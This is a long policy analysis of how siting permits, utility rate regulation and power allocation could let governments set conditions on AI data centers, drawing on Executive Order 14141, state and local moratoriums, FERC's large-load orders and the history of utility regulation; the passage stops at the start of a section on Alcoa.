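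The courts gave the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) wide latitude in acquiring land. During the Second World War, the reservoir behind Fontana Dam in North Carolina flooded a road that served 216 families. Rebuilding the road would have cost about $1.4 million, so the TVA set out to buy the families' land instead and add it to a national park. Some owners refused to sell, arguing that the TVA had no right to land that the water did not reach. The Supreme Court ruled for the TVA in 1946.

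In past electrification drives, compulsory purchase was fast because landowners could not refuse to sell. Data centers have little need for it, since even a thousand-acre site is small compared with a reservoir and developers can usually find a willing seller. Land for the power lines that serve them is harder to acquire, because one owner in the middle of the route can hold up the whole line.

### The lease terms in Executive Order 14141

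The US government came closest to the Norwegian approach in January 2025, when President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14141 six days before leaving office. The order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), directed the Departments of Defense and Energy each to look for at least three sites on their own land where private companies could build frontier data centers.

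The departments had only until February 28 to identify sites and until March 31 to invite proposals. Companies would then have 30 days to submit them. The departments would announce the winners by June 30 and aim to issue all construction permits by the end of the year. They would judge applicants on their finances, safety and security plans, labor standards and effect on other customers' electricity bills, among other things. The winners could own what they built, but their leases had to include a long list of terms.

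| Subject | What the lease had to include |
|---|---|
| Dates | A target of starting construction by January 1, 2026, and running at full capacity by December 31, 2027 |
| Power | Enough new clean generation to match the data center's use hour by hour |
| Costs | Payment by the companies for environmental reviews, transmission, eventual removal of the buildings, and rent at market value |
| Security | Federal cyber, supply-chain and physical security standards, which also covered model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) |
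| Evaluation | An agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute to help it research and evaluate models for national security and other serious risks |
| Investors | Disclosure of who financed the site and the models on it, and limits on anyone the departments considered a security concern |
| Government access | Use of the models for national security work, on terms at least as good as market rates |
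| Smaller companies | A plan to offer startups any computing capacity not needed for frontier training |
| Chips | A suitable share of advanced chips made in the United States, or a plan to qualify such chips for use |

Several of these terms have close Norwegian counterparts, including the deadlines, the preference for domestic suppliers and the share of output set aside for others. The terms on model weights and evaluation were new. They covered any model developed, run or stored at the site, so a data center's owner would have had to write them into its contract with the developer renting the machines.

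The evaluation term required only an agreement to cooperate. It set no standard for models to meet and did not let the institute stop a release. OpenAI and Anthropic had already signed voluntary agreements with the institute in August 2024. The lease would have made a similar arrangement compulsory for models at that site, but a developer could have avoided this for its most sensitive model by keeping it elsewhere. The order also allowed the departments to drop a term if they lacked the legal authority for it or judged that it did not serve the public interest.

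A developer's willingness to sign would have depended on how much time a federal site saved. If the site could open a year earlier than the best private one, the developer should accept terms that cost up to the value of that year ($543 million in the Carnegie example), but should accept no extra cost if a private site, such as a ranch in Texas, could open just as soon. Norway was in a stronger position because a company that wanted a particular waterfall had no substitute for it.

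### What replaced the order

President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, after 190 days. The departments had announced no winners by the June deadline, and no developer had signed a lease on the order's terms, so the new administration lost almost nothing by revoking it. If a data center had been half built under a signed lease, the administration would have had to negotiate to remove the terms, and the security requirements might have outlasted the order.

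The order that replaced Biden's provides the financial aid described in the previous section, but its text in the Federal Register is mostly about speeding up permits. It sets no terms on model weights, evaluations, investors or clean power. It directs the Environmental Protection Agency to revise rules that slow projects down and to find contaminated industrial land suitable for reuse. It also directs agencies to assess the effects of common construction work on endangered species once for the next ten years, so that they don't have to start again with every project. The order supports gas, coal and nuclear equipment, whereas Biden's required clean power.

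The order keeps the idea of building on federal land. The Departments of the Interior and Energy are to authorize projects on suitable sites after consulting industry, and the Defense Department is to lease land competitively, subject to the security needs of its bases. Departments no longer have to write security or evaluation terms into leases, but nothing in the order stops them from doing so in a particular lease.

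The Energy Department had already listed 16 possible sites in April 2025, with the same goal of having data centers running by the end of 2027. On July 24, the day after the revocation, it chose four of them: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It began inviting proposals from developers that autumn, and in October the Air Force offered land at five bases. The government once removed families from Oak Ridge and Savannah River to build nuclear weapons plants, so developers can now lease large sites there without new removals like those the TVA carried out.

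### States that refuse permission

States have mostly used their siting power to halt projects temporarily. In July 2026 New York became the first to do so statewide. Governor Kathy Hochul's Executive Order 62 pauses environmental permits for data centers of 50 MW or more for up to a year, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026). Every AI training campus of the kind now under construction is well above that size.

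New York's order is narrower than the word "moratorium" suggests, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) points out. According to another law firm's guide, DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), the state's environmental department must hold applications for certain permits until another agency finishes a statewide environmental study, unless the department had already judged the application complete. Towns can still issue their own permits, and facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medicine are exempt. Having broken ground does not exempt a project that still needs a state permit.

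New York has a lot to bargain over, with nearly 12 GW of demand waiting for a grid connection in May 2026, more than 8 GW of which had joined the queue in 2025. But the study covers power demand, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities. The order also calls for state officials to help towns negotiate for local hiring, infrastructure and community funds, and to consider making data centers pay upfront toward the grid. A developer could meet all of these demands without changing how it trains or releases a model.

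In June, lawmakers passed a stricter bill that would apply to facilities as small as 1 MW and add requirements on renewable energy, labor and public hearings. It had not yet reached Hochul in early December, according to Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*. If she signs it, a later governor will not be able to undo it without the legislature.

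In April 2026, before New York acted, Maine's legislature approved an 18-month pause on data centers above 20 MW (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill because lawmakers would not exempt a redevelopment project in Jay, a town that had lost its paper mill in 2023. The state instead ended tax incentives for data centers and set up an advisory council. One project with strong local support was enough to defeat the pause, which should make developers doubt similar threats from other states with struggling towns.

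Long and Webb (2026) report in *'I wouldn't call it panic'* that lawmakers in 15 states have introduced bills for a pause, and that a few members of Congress want a national one. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist they interviewed, said the industry worried less about New York itself than about the precedent. This makes sense because a developer can replace New York with another state fairly easily, but each additional state that closes to developers makes the remaining ones harder to bargain with.

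### Texas changes course

Texas had been one of the most eager hosts of data centers. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered utility regulators to stop approving new grid connections for them until the state had audited every project in the pipeline. The audit covers tax breaks, power, water, community impact and ownership, according to Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections*. The pause does not affect data centers already in operation. In September, with an election approaching, Abbott extended it to environmental permits, according to Cobler (2026), *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*. Abbott had previously welcomed the industry, so a developer cannot rely on a state's policy staying the same even between elections.

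The order proved hard to carry out. Two watchdog groups, FracTracker and Public Citizen, counted 35 permitting actions by Texas regulators in the weeks after the governor ordered the pause (Baddour 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). The state's environmental commission said it was complying (Foxhall 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*), but days later it suspended stormwater approvals for data center construction. Its certifications of air emissions and some pollution notices appeared to continue (Larned 2026, *TCEQ suspends stormwater approvals, other data center-related reviews appear unchanged*).

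The watchdogs that counted the 35 actions oppose the permits, and some of the actions may have been minor. Still, the dispute shows that a data center needs many separate approvals. A builder in Texas often gets stormwater approval by filing a notice under a general permit, which leaves no individual decision for a governor to block. To stop construction, a governor would have to find and suspend every approval of this kind.

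### Local pauses and how much they delay

Most American pauses on data center development are local. In a typical one, the city of Edmond, Oklahoma, will not accept applications to rezone land or build a data center. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the council voted in November to keep the pause until June 30, 2027, and that voters favored tighter control in 46 of 47 local ballot measures. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) found that some governments adopt a pause before any developer has arrived, to give themselves time to write rules.

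A temporary freeze on building is legally easier to defend than a permanent ban. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. The Court added that judges should be skeptical of freezes longer than a year. Projects that already have permits can usually go ahead.

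American governments passed 173 new moratoriums on data centers in June 2026, up from eight in June 2025 (Davis and Olson, 2026, *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*). By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). In October, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had a pause or a ban (Scripps News, 2026, *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers*).

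These pauses have delayed little so far. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis checked the affected projects one by one and found only three likely to be late. Those three account for about 2.3 GW of the 21 GW planned in the affected areas, equal to about 6 percent of the 38 GW the firm expects to open in 2027. The pauses tended to miss the project's site, block a permit it did not need, or come at the wrong time to delay it. The audit left out the Texas permit freeze, which could matter far more than all of these pauses.

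Most data center bans are in metropolitan areas, while most new data centers are going to rural ones (Tilton, 2026, *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*). When a suburb refuses a project, the developer can often find a county an hour away that wants the tax revenue, so the suburb has little leverage and its refusal mainly changes where the data center is built.

Refusing permits has more effect on projects that are not yet under construction. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) report in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* that, in the top 20 states, about three-quarters of the 33.8 GW due in 2027 was already under construction at the start of November. They forecast 62.2 GW nationwide for 2028, and builders have not started most of it. They call a prolonged Texas freeze the biggest single risk to that total. A government that wants to use siting power over frontier compute therefore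 has to act about two years before the chips start running.

### Why permits rarely mention AI models

Officials who issue permits answer to people who live near the site, who have good reason to care about noise, wells and electricity bills. These residents have much less reason to use their bargaining power to influence how a developer tests its models, since a dangerous model would be just as dangerous to them if the chips were in the next state. A town that asked for model evaluations would get a tiny share of the benefit but bear the whole loss if the developer built elsewhere.

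In the United States, since *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a government that demands part of someone's land in return for a building permit has had to show that the demand addresses a harm the building would cause. In 2013, the Supreme Court extended the rule to demands for money. A city can ask a developer to pay for a water main that its data center will use. It is unclear whether the rule would also apply to a demand for access to AI models, but zoning laws give cities power over land use, and a court would probably find that such a demand has too little to do with land use.

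The federal government has more freedom to set conditions as a landlord, because it owns the property and companies can lease elsewhere. It is also responsible for national security, so it has a reason to ask about model weights and foreign investors. Federal leases are therefore the best place for such conditions, but only if the land offers something private land lacks, such as a grid connection years earlier. Otherwise, strict terms would mostly send developers to private sites.

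Norway's record shows that siting conditions can last. Its reversion rule survived many changes of government because parliament had put it into law and companies had built dams under signed licenses. Biden's terms had neither protection. A future administration that wanted durable conditions would do better to sign a few leases quickly than to issue another ambitious order. Getting Congress to require the terms would be better still.

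So far, the evidence supports the prediction about split authority, at least in the United States. The claim that siting gives the clearest conditions is less secure for AI because it rests on one set of lease terms that nobody signed. That claim would be much stronger if the new federal leases required security standards or model evaluations and a later president kept those requirements. The prediction that permitting authorities will stick to land, water and bills would be wrong if several states made permits depend on how developers test or secure their models, and developers accepted those terms instead of moving.

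## Monopoly franchises, electricity rates and the right to connect

A data center that has all its permits still needs a power line, and in nearly all of the United States only the local utility may build that line. In exchange for this monopoly, the utility accepts public control of its prices and a duty to serve everyone in its territory. This gives regulators a good deal of power over what a data center pays and some power over when it connects. They have much less power to turn one away or to favor one AI developer over another.

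### Insull's proposal

Samuel Insull took over the Chicago Edison Company in 1892. It had more than 20 competitors, because the city council let almost anyone string wires, sometimes for a bribe. Two companies on the same street each had to pay for poles, wires and a power station, and lenders charged high interest to a company whose customers might leave for a rival. In 1898, as president of the industry's trade association, Insull told its members they should ask for regulation. Under his proposal, a state commission would set prices to cover costs plus a reasonable profit, and each company would get an exclusive territory.

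Most members were unenthusiastic at first. Over the next decade the number of towns running their own electric systems roughly tripled, and regulation began to look better to them than public ownership. Wisconsin and New York gave commissions power over electric companies in 1907, and about two-thirds of the states had done the same by 1916.

Under the new laws a utility had to publish its rates, treat similar customers alike and connect anyone in its territory who met the standard terms. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1898 that the Constitution barred states from setting rates too low to give a utility's investors a fair return. A utility could ask a customer to help pay for a long line extension and could take a reasonable time to build it. Today a utility cannot refuse to connect a data center because its managers dislike AI, but it can delay the connection for years if a substation has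 to be built first.

Economists still argue about who gained from the bargain. George Stigler and Claire Friedland compared regulated and unregulated states in 1962 and found no clear effect on prices. In 1978 Gregg Jarrell found that the first states to regulate had started with lower prices and profits than the others, and that both rose after regulation, which is consistent with the companies wanting protection from competition. But exclusive territories also made borrowing cheaper, and utilities used the money to build larger and more efficient plants.

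The franchise bargain binds the utility because the utility gets the monopoly. Its customers promise only to pay their bills and follow the technical rules. A state that wants a data center to make commitments about AI therefore has to offer it something more, such as an earlier connection.

### How a commission sets rates

A commission first works out how much money the utility needs in a year:

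**required revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × rate base)**

Operating costs include fuel, wages and repairs. Depreciation spreads the cost of a plant or line over its expected life. The rate base is the part of the utility's investment that customers have not yet paid off, so it shrinks as depreciation accumulates. The allowed return pays lenders and shareholders for the use of their money.

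Suppose a utility spends $2 billion on lines and substations for one data center and writes them off over 40 years. Depreciation is $50 million a year. If the allowed return is 7 percent, the utility earns $140 million in the first year. Customers must pay $190 million that year for the equipment, before operating costs or taxes.

The commission then divides the total among classes of customers, such as households, shops and factories, mainly according to the costs each class causes. A data center connected to high-voltage lines does not use the wires in residential streets, so it normally pays less per kilowatt-hour than a household. Insull also charged big customers less. Chicago's streetcar companies got cheap power because their demand kept expensive generators running, which lowered the average cost for everyone.

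The formula also affects what utilities want to build. A utility earns a return on a new line but nothing extra for fitting a customer into spare capacity on an old one. Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that a company regulated this way may buy too much capital equipment when its allowed return is higher than its cost of borrowing and raising equity. In the example, the utility's investors earn $140 million a year more if the data center gets new lines instead of a flexible connection to existing ones. A commission therefore has reason to check the utility's claim that a data center needs new lines.

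### When the data center leaves

If the data center closes after five years, customers will have paid off $250 million of the equipment, leaving $1.75 billion. If the utility's only other customers are one million households, each would owe $1,750 before any return to investors. With a 7 percent return, each household would pay about $173 more in the first year and a total of $3,955 over the remaining 35 years.

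A commission could make shareholders take some of the loss. In 1989 the Supreme Court upheld a Pennsylvania law that kept the cost of canceled nuclear plants out of customers' bills. But commissions have usually let a utility recover the cost of an investment that was prudent when it was made, and a utility with a legal duty to serve will argue that it had no choice. Deciding who would bear a loss is much easier before anyone builds the line.

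| Arrangement | Left for other customers when the data center's payments end | Per household, before return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rates with no long commitment | $1.75 billion | $1,750 |
| 12-year contract to pay the full yearly cost, used or not | $1.4 billion | $1,400 |
| The same contract, with the equipment written off over 12 years | Nothing | Nothing |
| Exit fee equal to the unpaid balance | Nothing | Nothing |
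| Full payment before construction | Nothing | Nothing |

A minimum-payment contract fully protects households only if it lasts for the whole write-off period or ends with a large enough exit fee. Shortening that period from 40 years to 12 raises the data center's first-year charge from $190 million to about $307 million. That is a large utility bill, but it is small compared with the cost of a 1 GW campus, whose chips alone cost tens of billions of dollars.

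The contract also protects the utility only if the company that signs it can pay. A developer may set up a separate company for each site, and if that company has no other assets, the utility needs cash collateral or a guarantee from a richer parent company. In a strong market the risk is small, because another data center would quickly take over the connection. The risk is much greater in a slump that closes many data centers at once and also weakens their parent companies.

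### Special rates and a voluntary pledge

States began writing these protections into special rates for data centers in 2025. In July, Ohio's commission required new data centers above 25 MW in AEP Ohio's territory to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. AEP Ohio then reported that requests had fallen from 30 GW to 13 GW. Many of the missing projects were probably speculative, though some may have been real ones that went elsewhere. In November, Virginia's commission approved a separate rate class for Dominion's customers of 25 MW or more, with 14-year contracts and minimum payments.

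Utilities also sign agreements with individual companies. Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026) cites one that FERC approved in November 2025 for Amazon's payments to PECO, Philadelphia's electric utility. Such agreements can reflect a particular site's costs, but standard rates are easier for outsiders to check.

The cost of generation is harder to assign than the cost of a substation, because every customer in a region draws on the same power plants. A New Jersey state report, *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), calls data centers the main reason the region currently risks a shortage. It urges regulators to assign data centers, as a class, the costs and risks of serving them.

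In March 2026 several of the largest technology companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House, promising to pay for the power supply and grid upgrades that their data centers need. Households cannot enforce the pledge, which becomes binding only when a commission puts its terms into a rate or a utility puts them into a contract. That the companies were willing to sign suggests they value a fast connection more than a cheap one.

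### How holding companies escaped the commissions

The early state commissions worked reasonably well while a utility and its owners were in the same state. In the 1920s, financiers including Insull bought control of utilities across the country through holding companies, whose main business was owning shares in other companies. By 1932, eight holding companies controlled 73 percent of the investor-owned industry.

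Investors could use holding companies to control large utilities with little money of their own. If voting stock makes up a fifth of a company's capital and half of that stock is enough for control, an investor can control a $1 billion utility with $100 million. If a holding company with the same mix of capital owns that $100 million stake, $10 million controls the holding company, and adding another layer cuts the amount to $1 million. A small fall in the utility's profits could wipe out the owners at the top, which is partly why several of these groups collapsed in the early 1930s.

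Holding companies could raise almost any term in the rate formula. They sold management, engineering and construction services to their own utilities at inflated prices, which increased operating costs and the rate base. They also sold plants from one subsidiary to another at higher and higher prices. A state commission could see the charges in the local utility's accounts, but it usually had no power to inspect the books of a parent company in New York or Chicago to find out what the services had really cost.

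Sales across state lines created another gap in regulation. A Rhode Island utility sold electricity to a company in Attleboro, Massachusetts, and Rhode Island's commission approved a higher price. In 1927 the Supreme Court ruled that neither state could regulate such a sale, because it was interstate commerce. Congress could have regulated it but had not yet done so.

### The two laws of 1935

Congress passed two remedies together in August 1935, after a long federal investigation and fierce lobbying by the companies. The Public Utility Holding Company Act placed the groups under the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervised their finances and dealings with their own subsidiaries. The act also required most of them to shrink to a single connected system. The number of registered holding companies fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 in 1958. Congress repealed the act in 2005, and large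 holding companies again own utilities in many states, though federal and state regulators now have more access to their books.

The Federal Power Act closed the Attleboro gap by giving a federal commission, now FERC, authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales, meaning sales to a company that will resell the power. States kept authority over retail sales, local distribution and power plants. The act requires FERC-regulated rates to be just and reasonable and forbids utilities from giving any customer an undue preference.

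Regulators still have to watch dealings between related companies. FERC approved an arrangement on November 19, 2026 for NiSource Generation Company to supply its sister utility in northern Indiana, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*. NiSource set up the generation company so that the utility could serve large loads while protecting its captive customers. Such arrangements often moved costs onto households in the 1920s, but this one should prevent that, provided regulators can see what each company charges the other.

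The 1935 division suited an industry in which a factory bought power from its local utility and rarely affected anyone in another state. A 1 GW data center is also a retail customer, but it can require new transmission lines across several states and raise wholesale prices throughout a region.

### FERC's first steps on data centers

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to consider national rules for connecting large loads, those above 20 MW, to the transmission system. He used a little-known power to propose rules to the commission, which is otherwise independent of the Energy Department. Many state officials saw the proposal as a federal takeover of their role. FERC received more than 3,500 pages of comments, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026).

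FERC started with the narrower problem of data centers that connect beside a power plant in PJM's territory. Under PJM's existing rules, such a data center could avoid paying its full share of grid costs while still relying on the grid if the plant broke down. In its December *Order On Show Cause Proceeding Directing Compliance Filings Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025), FERC found that part of these rules shifted costs to other customers and ordered PJM to require one of three kinds of transmission service.

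A data center can pay for ordinary service covering all its demand, or it can reserve a fixed amount of grid power, either firm or non-firm, and take no more than that. For example, a 500 MW data center that gets 400 MW from a power plant next door might reserve only 100 MW. If the plant fails, the data center must cut its use to 100 MW or start its own generators. In *Commissioner Rosner's Concurrence*, David Rosner defended the principle that a data center should pay in line with its actual use of the grid.

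The commission claimed authority over transmission service and the power plant's connection. But it declined to fully settle who regulates the retail customer's connection, as Sidley's *FERC Charts a New Path for Large Load Co-Location in PJM* (2026) points out.

Another dispute concerned the duty to serve more directly. PJM's independent market monitor wanted large loads to wait in a queue until the region had enough power plants and lines to serve them. In November 2025 it filed a complaint to establish that PJM could refuse them until then. PJM's board preferred to connect them and make those without their own supply cut their use in a shortage. FERC denied the complaint in March 2026, RTO Insider reports. A regional grid operator that cannot refuse a customer has little leverage over it, even when the region is short of power.

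### The orders of June 2026

On June 18, 2026, FERC issued separate orders to all six regional grid operators it regulates. Each operator had 60 days to defend its rules for large loads or explain how it would change them. FERC asked all six to address the same five subjects: the application process, cost shifting, data centers that share a site with a power plant, flexible service, and joint studies of power plants and nearby large loads. Each operator also had 30 days to report how it would secure enough generation.

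FERC's order to PJM, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), shows why the commission was in a hurry. PJM expected its peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 GW. One Ohio utility expected new loads to nearly triple its peak by 2032. FERC proposed to define a large load as a new customer of at least 50 MW on a high-voltage line, well above the Energy Department's threshold. It also told PJM to avoid disrupting existing deals, so the new rules will have the least effect on the data centers that are furthest along.

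FERC bases its legal argument on costs. When a data center needs a new transmission line, the cost goes into a transmission rate that FERC regulates, even if the data center buys its electricity at retail. According to White & Case, the commission considers that link broad enough to support all the reforms in its orders. FERC says states will still choose power plants, decide where customers connect and regulate retail sales. The argument is plausible for transmission costs, but it weakens the more directly a rule controls what retail customers do.

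The orders apply only to the regional operators, as Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center Large Load Interconnections* (2026) notes, so they do not set a national standard. FERC could still write a wider rule. Most of the Southeast has no such operator, and most of Texas is outside FERC's authority over transmission rates. A developer that dislikes one region's terms can therefore look to another region, much as holding companies looked for ways to stay outside the commissions' authority.

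Consumer advocates from five states thought the PJM order was too weak. They complained that FERC had not addressed how to allocate the costs of the upgrades large loads need, according to Howland's *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (2026). Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026) describes the order's standard payment agreement as a way to make large loads bear the costs and risks of those upgrades. But the advocates have a point, because a payment agreement protects other customers only after someone has decided which upgrades the data center caused. That is much harder to decide for a line 200 miles away that also serves three cities than for a substation at the data center's gate.

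### PJM's rejected plan

In August 2026, PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) set out new terms for large loads that did not bring their own new supply. In an emergency, utilities would have cut power to these customers first. From the 2029/2030 auction, PJM would also have excluded their demand when calculating how much generating capacity to buy, so that it would not raise the price for everyone else. PJM argued that the plan was consistent with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge.

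FERC rejected most of PJM's plan on October 9, finding that it intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). FERC accepted only a definition of large loads and a registry to track them. The companies' White House pledge could not make up for the rejected parts, because it did not extend FERC's authority.

PJM covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. If each state now writes its own rules, a data center in a lenient state could keep ordinary service while households in another state bear part of the same shortage. The states could agree on a common rule, but those hoping to attract data centers have a reason to refuse. FERC found that PJM had not shown part of the plan to be fair, so it might approve a better-supported version.

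FERC has been more willing to let PJM buy additional power. On September 29 it accepted a plan to procure new generation outside the usual process, but suspended the plan for five months and opened a hearing on matters including who should pay. The Energy Department urged PJM to track which data centers are built, scaled back or abandoned (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). Without such records, customers who never asked for a new power plant could easily be billed for it.

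### The filings of November 16

The operators could ask FERC to pause the June proceedings for up to 90 days while they wrote their own reforms, so their answers arrived together on November 16, according to National Law Review. Five operators filed different plans (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*).

PJM (2026) wants to study new power plants and large loads together and finish in one year instead of two. Applicants would have to show earlier that they had the money and were ready to build, which should remove some speculative projects. The plan also creates new transmission services for large loads. A joint study could avoid unnecessary lines when a power plant and a data center are close together, but one applicant's withdrawal can change the results for both kinds of project.

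John Miller of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, a group of large electricity customers, expects the plan to delay both power plants and data centers. In *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, Miller (2026) calls the combined process a "mega queue". The association's members have an interest in getting connected quickly, so the objection is at least evidence that some likely beneficiaries doubt the one-year promise.

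The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the Great Plains, already has a faster process. According to Orrick, the pool aims to decide on large loads within 90 days and can offer non-firm service for up to seven years while crews build the upgrades needed for firm service. Seven years is longer than the useful life of many AI chips, so some developers might never need the upgrades.

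FERC had not ruled on the November filings by the start of December. It normally has 60 days to act on a proposed rate change, so the first decisions could come in mid-January 2027.

The same day, PJM filed a second proposal, which would require data centers to stay connected to the grid through routine disturbances on transmission lines. According to PJM (2026), the largest sudden loss of data center demand in its history came on July 22, when data centers drawing nearly 3.9 GW switched to their own generators after such a disturbance. Losing that much demand at once can push voltage and frequency out of their normal range.

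A national version may follow. In October the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes reliability standards under FERC's supervision, asked to create official categories for owners and operators of "computational loads". A 2005 law gives FERC authority, for reliability purposes, over everyone who uses the high-voltage system. Registration could therefore place federal duties on the companies that own and run data centers without going through their utilities. An AI developer that rents its computing might still not be covered. The duties would concern electrical behavior, not how anyone trains or tests a model.

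### What counts as undue discrimination

Two 300 MW data centers that connect to the same substation and use power in the same way have the same effect on the grid, even if one houses an AI developer that tests its models carefully and the other houses one that does not. If the utility charged the careless developer more or made it wait longer to connect, that developer would have a strong claim of undue discrimination.

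Regulators can treat customers differently when the difference relates to the cost or reliability of service. They can consider size, voltage, timing, willingness to accept interruptions and the risk of unpaid bills. Sometimes they can single out an industry. In 2018 a public utility in Grant County, Washington, created a higher rate for cryptocurrency miners and other "evolving industries", citing the risk that these customers would go bankrupt or that new regulation would end their business. The miners sued, and the federal courts sided with the utility.

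A careless AI developer might also be more likely to lose its business through lawsuits or a government shutdown, and a utility could perhaps ask for more collateral on that ground. But the developer could satisfy the utility by posting the collateral, without changing its conduct. The utility would also need evidence that careless developers are worse credit risks, and at present a company that gains customers by moving fast could be a better one.

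A 1976 Supreme Court decision shows how courts might respond to a more ambitious rule. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, had asked FERC's predecessor to ban employment discrimination by the companies it regulated, arguing that the law required it to serve the public interest. The Court agreed that ending discrimination was an important national goal, but ruled that "public interest" in the energy laws referred mainly to plentiful supply at reasonable prices. The commission could keep the costs of illegal discrimination out of customers' bills, but it had no general authority to police hiring. AI safety is even further from the commission's work, because it concerns the conduct of a utility's customer or the customer's tenant.

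PJM's experience suggests the same. Its plan treated customers differently depending on whether they brought new power supplies, which plainly matters to the grid, but FERC refused to accept the distinction without a better justification. A distinction based on model testing would be much harder to justify.

Some lawyers read the powers of state commissions more broadly. David Farnsworth, Jason Rich and Michael Dworkin, a former chair of Vermont's commission, argued in 2001 that many state laws allow, and sometimes require, commissions to consider environmental harm. Someone who wanted conditions on AI could make a similar argument from a state law that mentions public safety or the general welfare. The comparison is imperfect because generating electricity pollutes directly, while the danger from an AI model comes from what people do with the electricity. A commission that accepted the argument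 would have trouble explaining why it should not also judge the products of chemical plants and weapons factories. The argument might succeed in a state with unusually broad laws, but a developer would have good reason to appeal.

### What a new law could change

Legislatures have more freedom than commissions because they wrote the duty to serve and can amend it. In 2022 British Columbia ordered its public utility to stop connecting new cryptocurrency mines for 18 months, partly because they used a lot of power and created few jobs. Conifex, a timber company that planned to host such mines, challenged the order as discriminatory, but the courts upheld it. The province has since decided to make data centers compete for a limited amount of power, which lets it compare their wider benefits.

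An American state could require any data center above a certain size to show that the developers using it comply with AI safety law. Utility engineers have no expertise in judging models, so a specialized agency would have to certify compliance, and the utility would only check for the certificate. The law would also have to say what happens when the data center's owner complies but a tenant does not. Cutting off the whole site would punish other tenants, so the requirement would work better if cloud contracts let the owner remove a single developer.

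Governments have occasionally cut off electricity to enforce unrelated rules. In August 2020 Los Angeles cut power to a rented house whose occupants kept holding large parties during the pandemic. The city owned the utility, and the violation was easy to prove. A dispute over whether an AI developer had tested a model properly would be much harder to settle, and a state that cut power before a fair hearing would probably lose in court. A state law could also violate the Constitution if it favored local companies, or conflict with federal law if it interfered with transmission service. Congress could prevent that conflict by amending the Federal Power Act.

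The federal government has another option in the Tennessee Valley, where the president appoints the board of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). The board sets the TVA's rates and decides whether to approve new loads above 100 MW, as it did for xAI's data center in Memphis in 2024. The TVA has to follow the law that created it, and its local distributors have their own duties to customers, but it has more discretion than an ordinary utility. If any American power supplier starts asking about AI safety without a new law, the TVA is a likely candidate.

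Otherwise, utility regulation will probably keep producing longer contracts, larger deposits and more flexible connections. That prediction would be wrong if a state commission or FERC, acting under existing law, gave an AI developer a better rate or an earlier connection because of how the developer tested or secured its models, and the courts upheld the decision.

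## Who gets electricity when there is not enough

When electricity is short, regulated rates rarely rise fast enough to determine who goes without, so officials need another way to allocate it. They may rank customers in law, so that households come before factories, or sell interruptible power to customers who agree in advance to accept cuts. In an emergency, they may order a supplier to serve one customer ahead of the rest. They may also invite applications for a limited amount of power and choose among them.

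These choices determine who can expand, so a shortage ought to give a government unusual influence over which companies grow and what equipment they use. One long American test of this is the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells hydroelectric power from the Columbia River. Aluminum smelters were among its largest customers for about sixty years.

### Bonneville's first aluminum contract

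Congress created the Bonneville Power Administration in 1937 and put publicly owned utilities and cooperatives first in line for its power. J.D. Ross, its first administrator, did not want aluminum smelters because they used a lot of power and employed few people, according to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a regional planning body. People now make the same complaint about data centers.

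But Bonneville began with more power than it could sell. Fifteen months after its generators started, it had one short-term customer, according to a 1941 article in *Time*, and voters in Eugene, Portland, Tacoma and Spokane later rejected its power. Members of Congress were asking about its low revenues. Ross died in 1939, and that December the next permanent administrator, Paul Raver, signed a contract to supply 32.5 MW to a smelter that the Aluminum Company of America (Alcoa) would build at Vancouver, Washington. Alcoa eventually signed three 20-year contracts for a total of 97.5 MW, according to *Corridors of Power* (Kramer 2010), a history the agency commissioned.

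Alcoa was then the only American producer of new aluminum, and the Justice Department had been suing since 1937 to break it up as a monopoly. Bonneville, also a federal agency, needed the revenue, so it helped Alcoa expand despite the lawsuit.

### How Alcoa got its rivals

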